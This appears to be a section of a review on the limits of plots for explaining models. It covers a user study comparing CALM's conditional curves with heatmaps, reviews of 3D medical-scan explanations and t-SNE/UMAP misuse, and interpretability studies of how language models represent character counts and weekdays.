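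The researchers compared CALM with an additive model that includes interactions between pairs of features. They asked 25 people, 13 of whom described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, about the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals. Everyone used CALM's conditional curves and, later, the other model's main curve and heatmaps. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Question about predicted changes | Conditional curves | Main curve and heatmaps |
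|---|---|---|
| How long until the prediction falls by 50 rentals | 40% | 12% |
| The other question | 68% | 56% |
| Both questions | 54% | 34% |

With 25 people, the percentages correspond to 27 correct answers out of 50 for CALM and 17 out of 50 for the heatmaps. Most of the difference comes from one question, which ten people answered correctly with CALM and three with the heatmaps.

Participants also had to estimate how much a feature contributed to a prediction, but Gkolemis and colleagues do not report a separate accuracy for these answers. In a warm-up with an artificial model, participants using CALM's curves answered 83.2% of five questions correctly. The heatmaps appeared only with the bicycle data, so they have no comparable score. Comparing contributions would also be difficult, because a heatmap shows the joint effect of two features and does not determine how much of it comes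 from the hour.

The order of the tasks is the study's biggest weakness. Everyone used CALM first, after instructions and practice with its curves. Practice may have improved the results for CALM, and tiredness may have worsened those for the heatmaps. The order may also have helped the heatmaps, because people had already thought about bicycle rentals by the time they reached them. Gkolemis and colleagues advise readers to consider the task order when interpreting the comparison.

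Lack of experience probably doesn't explain why people did badly with heatmaps. The 13 advanced or expert participants answered 65.4% of the questions correctly with CALM and 30.8% with the heatmaps. The experts who tested FINCH also struggled to separate main effects from interactions.

The difficulty was more likely that readers had to combine several plots. In the bicycle model that Gkolemis and colleagues describe, the hour has a main curve and appears in seven heatmaps. To find the full effect of a change in the hour, a reader has to look up the change in all eight plots and add the results. In 2019, Szepannek left open how well people can combine partial dependence plots in their heads. The user study's results suggest that they do it poorly, but two questions and 25 people are too few to settle it.

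Participants read CALM's plots more accurately, but keeping the plots simple makes the model's predictions less accurate. On the bicycle data, CALM's typical error was 62 rentals, compared with 55 for the model with heatmaps and 39 for a boosted tree model with no such restrictions.

### Interactions of higher order

None of these studies varied the number of variables in the interaction that people had to find. The loan questions each covered one feature's influence, and Kruschel's curves came from models without interactions. Participants in the CALM study answered questions about the hour in a single bicycle model. The evidence for Halford's limit of about four variables therefore still comes from bar graphs of invented data.

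A better test could use models with known formulas, such as g, f and h, whose most complex parts involve one, two and three features respectively. One group would get scores, another would get plots, and a third would get both. All groups would answer the same questions, including which features interact and how the prediction changes when two features change together. The researchers would need to hide the features' real names, vary the order of the tasks, and include a group with uninformative explanations. Comparing accuracy across the three models would show whether plots lose their advantage, if they have one, as interactions become more complex.

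The same test could be run on real data. Gkolemis and colleagues fitted CALM to the bicycle data with one, two or three successive conditions, which let it represent interactions of up to two, three or four features. Plotting the effect of the hour then took two, four or eight curves. More conditions made the model more accurate, closing 43%, 62% and 71% of the gap in error between a purely additive model and the boosted trees. The researchers think people can answer questions from two curves at a glance but not from eight, though they did not test readers on all three versions.

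## Reviews and case reports of plots used in research

Participants in the user studies read plots that somebody else had prepared, while researchers who study a model choose their own. The relations these researchers want to show often need more dimensions than a plot has. Reviews of published papers show how researchers usually deal with this problem, and a few detailed studies of language models show how to test whether a simple picture is right.

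### Explanations of three-dimensional medical scans

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of images covering a volume of the body, and many models process the whole volume at once. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies that explain predictions from such data. The explanations are mostly relevance scores, one for each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) or small region. A full plot of these scores has four variables, three for position and one for the score.

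In 30 of the studies, the model used the full volume, but 29 of these studies showed the explanations mainly in two dimensions, typically as slices with the scores in colour. The exception was Respond-CAM, a 2018 method that showed three-dimensional contours and surfaces next to the slices. It used images of cell structures rather than scans of patients.

If a scan has 128 voxels along each side, three slices, one in each standard direction, show only about 2.3% of the voxels. The reader cannot tell how far a coloured region extends beyond the slice, or whether spots on two slices belong to the same region. This matters for a disease such as Alzheimer's, where a prediction can depend on patterns spread across the brain.

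People can see three spatial dimensions and often do well with rotatable views of physical structures, so the limits of human perception do not explain the use of slices well. But radiologists are used to slices, and in three-dimensional drawings, outer parts hide inner ones and the picture changes with the viewpoint, the transparency and the lowest score that the software draws. Bhati and colleagues therefore recommend three-dimensional views in addition to slices.

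Grad-CAM and its relatives, which 21 of the 32 studies used, lose some detail before anything is plotted because they compute scores in a late layer of the network, where the scan's resolution is lower. If the network halves the resolution four times, a scan with 128 voxels per side is reduced to 8 blocks per side. Each score then covers 4,096 voxels, or about 4.1 cubic centimetres if a voxel is one millimetre wide. A three-dimensional display cannot recover a small lesion blurred into such a block.

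None of this shows that flat views harm patients. Bhati and colleagues did not examine whether such views change diagnoses or treatment, and they call for direct tests with clinicians. A radiologist who can scroll through every slice also sees much more than a reader of a paper with three pictures.

Only four of the 32 studies measured the quality of their explanations numerically. Most of the others inspected them visually or compared them with known anatomy. This is weak evidence, because a heatmap may highlight a tumour that the model did not use. The figure of 29 out of 30 describes only the studies in the review. The team did not keep complete records of its searches, so nobody can fully repeat the selection.

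### Audits of t-SNE and UMAP maps

Slices accurately show the positions of what they include, but they leave out most of a volume. Maps made with t-SNE or UMAP include every case but distort the distances between them.

To find out how researchers use them, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, examined 136 papers published since 2008. Visual analytics combines automatic analysis with interactive graphics. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Jeon and colleagues sorted the uses into seven tasks and judged from earlier benchmarks and user studies which methods suited each one:

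| Task | What the analyst wants to know | Better suited methods |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour identification | Which cases resemble this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Which cases belong to no group? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | Which groups are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance | How different are two cases? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Class separability | How far apart are known classes? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
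| Cluster distance | How different are two groups? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |
| Cluster density | How varied is a group? | PCA, multidimensional scaling |

They counted a use as misuse when the task depended on something the method does not aim to preserve. The chosen methods were mostly suitable for the first three tasks, but much less often for the other four. t-SNE had the most cases of misuse, while UMAP had the highest rate. About half of the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were also unsuitable, so the problem is not limited to t-SNE and UMAP.

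In 44% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of method. Well-known guides to reading t-SNE and UMAP maps appeared in 2016 and 2019, but the pattern was similar in papers published after them. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use such maps in their research. Four knew of only t-SNE, UMAP and PCA. Three said they used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise a less familiar method.

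A mismatch between method and task does not prove that a paper's conclusion is wrong, and Jeon and colleagues did not reanalyse the data. They also judged methods by name alone, because hardly any of the papers reported the methods' settings, which can change a map considerably.

Their classification may be too generous in counting outlier identification as a suitable task for t-SNE. They count it mainly because people did well at it with t-SNE and UMAP in an earlier user study. But Bergam and colleagues showed that t-SNE pulls outliers towards the other cases. An analyst who looks for fraud on a t-SNE map could therefore miss it, even though the audit would count her use of the map as correct.

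The audit covers papers from visualization journals and conferences, and researchers in other fields have different habits. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reviews work in biology, chemistry, physics and business, where PCA is much more common than t-SNE or UMAP. Researchers in these fields frequently use maps to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, sometimes in ways that may lead to bias or false interpretations. De Bodt and colleagues instead recommend using maps to find hypotheses and testing them by other means.

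### How a language model counts characters

Studies of language models have an advantage over most of these papers, because researchers can change a model's internal vectors and see whether its predictions change as their picture suggests. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025).

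A language model receives text as tokens, which are numbered words or parts of words, so its input does not show how long a line is. Yet Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text that has a fixed line width and break lines in the right places. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space before it and a full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, so the model has to start a new line.

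Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the model's internal vectors at an early layer, then ran PCA on the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95% of the variance among the averages. That percentage excludes variation among individual vectors with the same character count.

Six dimensions do not fit in one picture, so the researchers drew two, with three components each. The averages form a curve that resembles a helix in the first picture and has a more complicated twist in the second. A reader has to combine the two to get any idea of the whole curve.

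A linear formula can predict the character count from the model's vectors with an R² of 0.985. This score alone would have been misleading, because a reader might conclude that the model stores the count along a straight line. Fitting 150 distinguishable positions on a line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. A curve in several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart without long vectors.

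The curve's ripples may simply come from packing many values into few dimensions, even though they look meaningful. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points did not represent anything, yet they settled into a similar rippled curve.

Three interventions tested the researchers' account:

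- **Removing the dimensions.** They set the vectors' values in the character-count dimensions to zero. This made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they also removed randomly chosen dimensions.
- **Changing the count.** In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the model's position in the six dimensions with the average position for another count. This was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.
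- **Distracting the model.** Parts of the model called attention heads look back at earlier tokens, and some of them look for the previous line break when counting. The researchers noticed that some of these heads also look at the symbols "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect.

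The first two interventions are good evidence that the model uses these six dimensions but weaker evidence about the curve's shape, because swapping one average for another could work just as well if the 150 averages were arranged differently.

The better evidence about shape is how the model compares the current count with the line width, which has its own curve. The two curves point in rather different directions in the model's vectors, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 (1 means the same direction). One attention head rotates them so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger line width, so the head responds when the line is nearly full. It could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17 on its own, but several heads with different rotations can together.

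The researchers also drew these similarities as a heatmap, with the count on one axis and the line width on the other. The heatmap shows the alignment without reducing the curves to three dimensions, because each square represents a similarity that a program calculated from the longer vectors. Analysts can use the same approach for any question about pairs.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a language model's vectors with an ideal helix in three dimensions. For counts from 20 to 300, the helix has an R² of only 0.18. Removing its three dimensions had little effect at first, but line-breaking errors increased as the lines got wider. These findings are compatible with the six-dimensional result, which covers counts up to 150 and does not require a perfect helix. But a reader who takes a plot of the helix for the whole structure could miss much of it.

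### Circles for weekdays and months

The character-counting study built on earlier work that had found simpler shapes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) presented evidence that some concepts need at least two dimensions, whereas many researchers had assumed that a language model represents each concept along a single direction.

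The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each of a model's vectors as a sum of just a few of them. Each direction acts as a detector for something in the text. Specialists also call these detectors features, though they are not input variables. They grouped similar detectors and plotted what each group represented. In GPT-2, an older language model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order.

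The circles were usually clearest in the second and third PCA components. The first component mostly showed how strongly the detectors responded, so a standard plot of the first two could have hidden the pattern.

A model can have such a circle without being able to calculate with it. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" The newer models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered 31 and 29 correctly. To test whether these models used their circles, Engels and colleagues moved the vector for one day to another day's position on the circle and set everything else in the vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

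In the plots, positions between days also seemed to have a meaning. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the vector slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. A reader could conclude that the circle represents time continuously.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea and found that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states. They moved a weekday's vector around the ring in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output changed little when the vector was near a day and quickly when it was between days. An earlier team had seen smooth changes, but had moved the vector at a late layer, close to the output.

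They also looked for the time of day, using sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Changing the hour moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees within the plane, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as far as changing the hour did.

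An intervention confirmed that the small shifts barely affected the hour that the model predicted for a train. Moving the vector halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours, so someone who studied only the flat plot would have looked for the time of day in the wrong directions.

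Researchers produced the smooth ring by fitting a curve through seven averages. The order of the days around the ring is real, but the curve between them is a guess about values nobody observed. Gupta and colleagues studied only weekdays, which are separate categories, so their work does not show whether a continuous quantity such as colour would behave differently.

### Simplified views and new kinds of input

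A simple picture can also be accurate for familiar inputs and fail for new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. (Dan Friedman is not the Friedman who introduced partial dependence.) They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks that included matching brackets and completing code. They then simplified the models with methods such as dimensionality reduction and clustering, and compared the simplified models' predictions with those of the originals.

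The simplified versions matched the original models better on the kinds of input used in training than on new kinds. In some cases the original handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version failed. In others the simplified version did better, which is just as misleading because someone relying on it would overestimate the original.

The example model f = x1 + 3·x2·x3 shows how this can happen. If x3 stays between −0.1 and 0.1 in the available data, the curve for x1 accounts for 97% of the variance in the predictions, and an analyst might reasonably ignore the interaction. If x3 later varies between −1 and 1, the same curve accounts for only 25%, even though the model has not changed.

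The same caution applies to the 95% in the character-counting study and to Szepannek and Lübke's Υ, which measures how closely a partial dependence plot matches a model's predictions. Both depend on the cases the researchers used, and the missing dimensions could become important in other cases. Interventions on familiar text do not rule this out, so researchers need to repeat them on new kinds of input.

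### Programs that search for structure

A program can look for patterns in far more dimensions than a person can see. It can then report a short list, a score or a simpler picture, so nobody has to inspect the full structure.

Engels and colleagues automated part of their search. For each of 1,000 groups of detectors in GPT-2, a program measured whether the plotted points could be split into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A true circle should not split in either way. The groups for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, so someone who looked only at the top 30 would have found all three.

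But this program examined projections onto two PCA components at a time, so it could easily miss a structure that needs three or more dimensions together, just as plots of two features don't show the interaction in h = x1·x2·x3. Engels and colleagues found few other patterns they could interpret, and one explanation they suggest is that most such structures have more than two dimensions.

The programs in the 2025 character-counting study did not depend on flat projections. One learned 10 million detectors for the model's internal vectors. Another traced which detectors influenced a particular prediction and drew them as a network. For the "aluminum" example, the network linked detectors for the previous line's width and the current position to detectors for the distance from the limit, and linked those to the prediction of a line break.

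This report gave the researchers information they had failed to find by hand. Until then, they had been trying to predict quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. The program's results led them to ten detectors for the character count, each responding to a range such as 35 to 55 characters.

The results were still hard to understand. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of detectors that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. Reading examples of text did not make the differences clear, so they had to test the detectors on specially constructed text. They call the extra effort of understanding so many pieces a "complexity tax". Here they could replace many interacting detectors with a few curves and rotations, but they had to find that simpler description themselves. They would like programs to find such shapes automatically, and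 they expect better automatic labels and AI agents to speed up the work.

Gupta and colleagues measured how a small change in a vector at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B affects the vector at layer 28. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the complete answer for every starting point is a table of about 16.8 million numbers, which no plot could show in full. They used a program to reduce each table to a single measure of sensitivity and map the results around the weekday ring. The map has seven spokes of low sensitivity, one for each day.

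Like a relevance score, this measure discards most of the information. It shows how strongly the later vector responds, but not which changes cause the response. The researchers therefore also measured changes along the ring, outwards from its centre and in other directions. The sevenfold pattern appeared in all these directions in Llama and Mistral, but in GPT-2 XL it was clear mainly along the ring.

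Another experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* used a shape as a training target. A model trained to arrange its character counts in an ideal helix misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 8.4 for a straight line. Training directly on the line-breaking task reduced the error to 4.6. Training towards a shape that people can easily recognise and describe therefore did not teach the model everything it needed for the task.

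Programs can therefore search without the limits of a page or three-dimensional space, but a person reading the result can still relate only a limited number of variables. A network of detectors can be as hard to follow as a large set of plots, and if a program summarises the network in one sentence, the reader needs some way to check that sentence.

Interventions can provide part of that check, because researchers can see whether changing the six dimensions moves a line break without having to picture them. But the researchers could run this test only because they knew the relevant quantity was the number of characters, which a computer can easily count. Gurnee and colleagues expect the geometric approach to be much harder for concepts that nobody knows how to measure.
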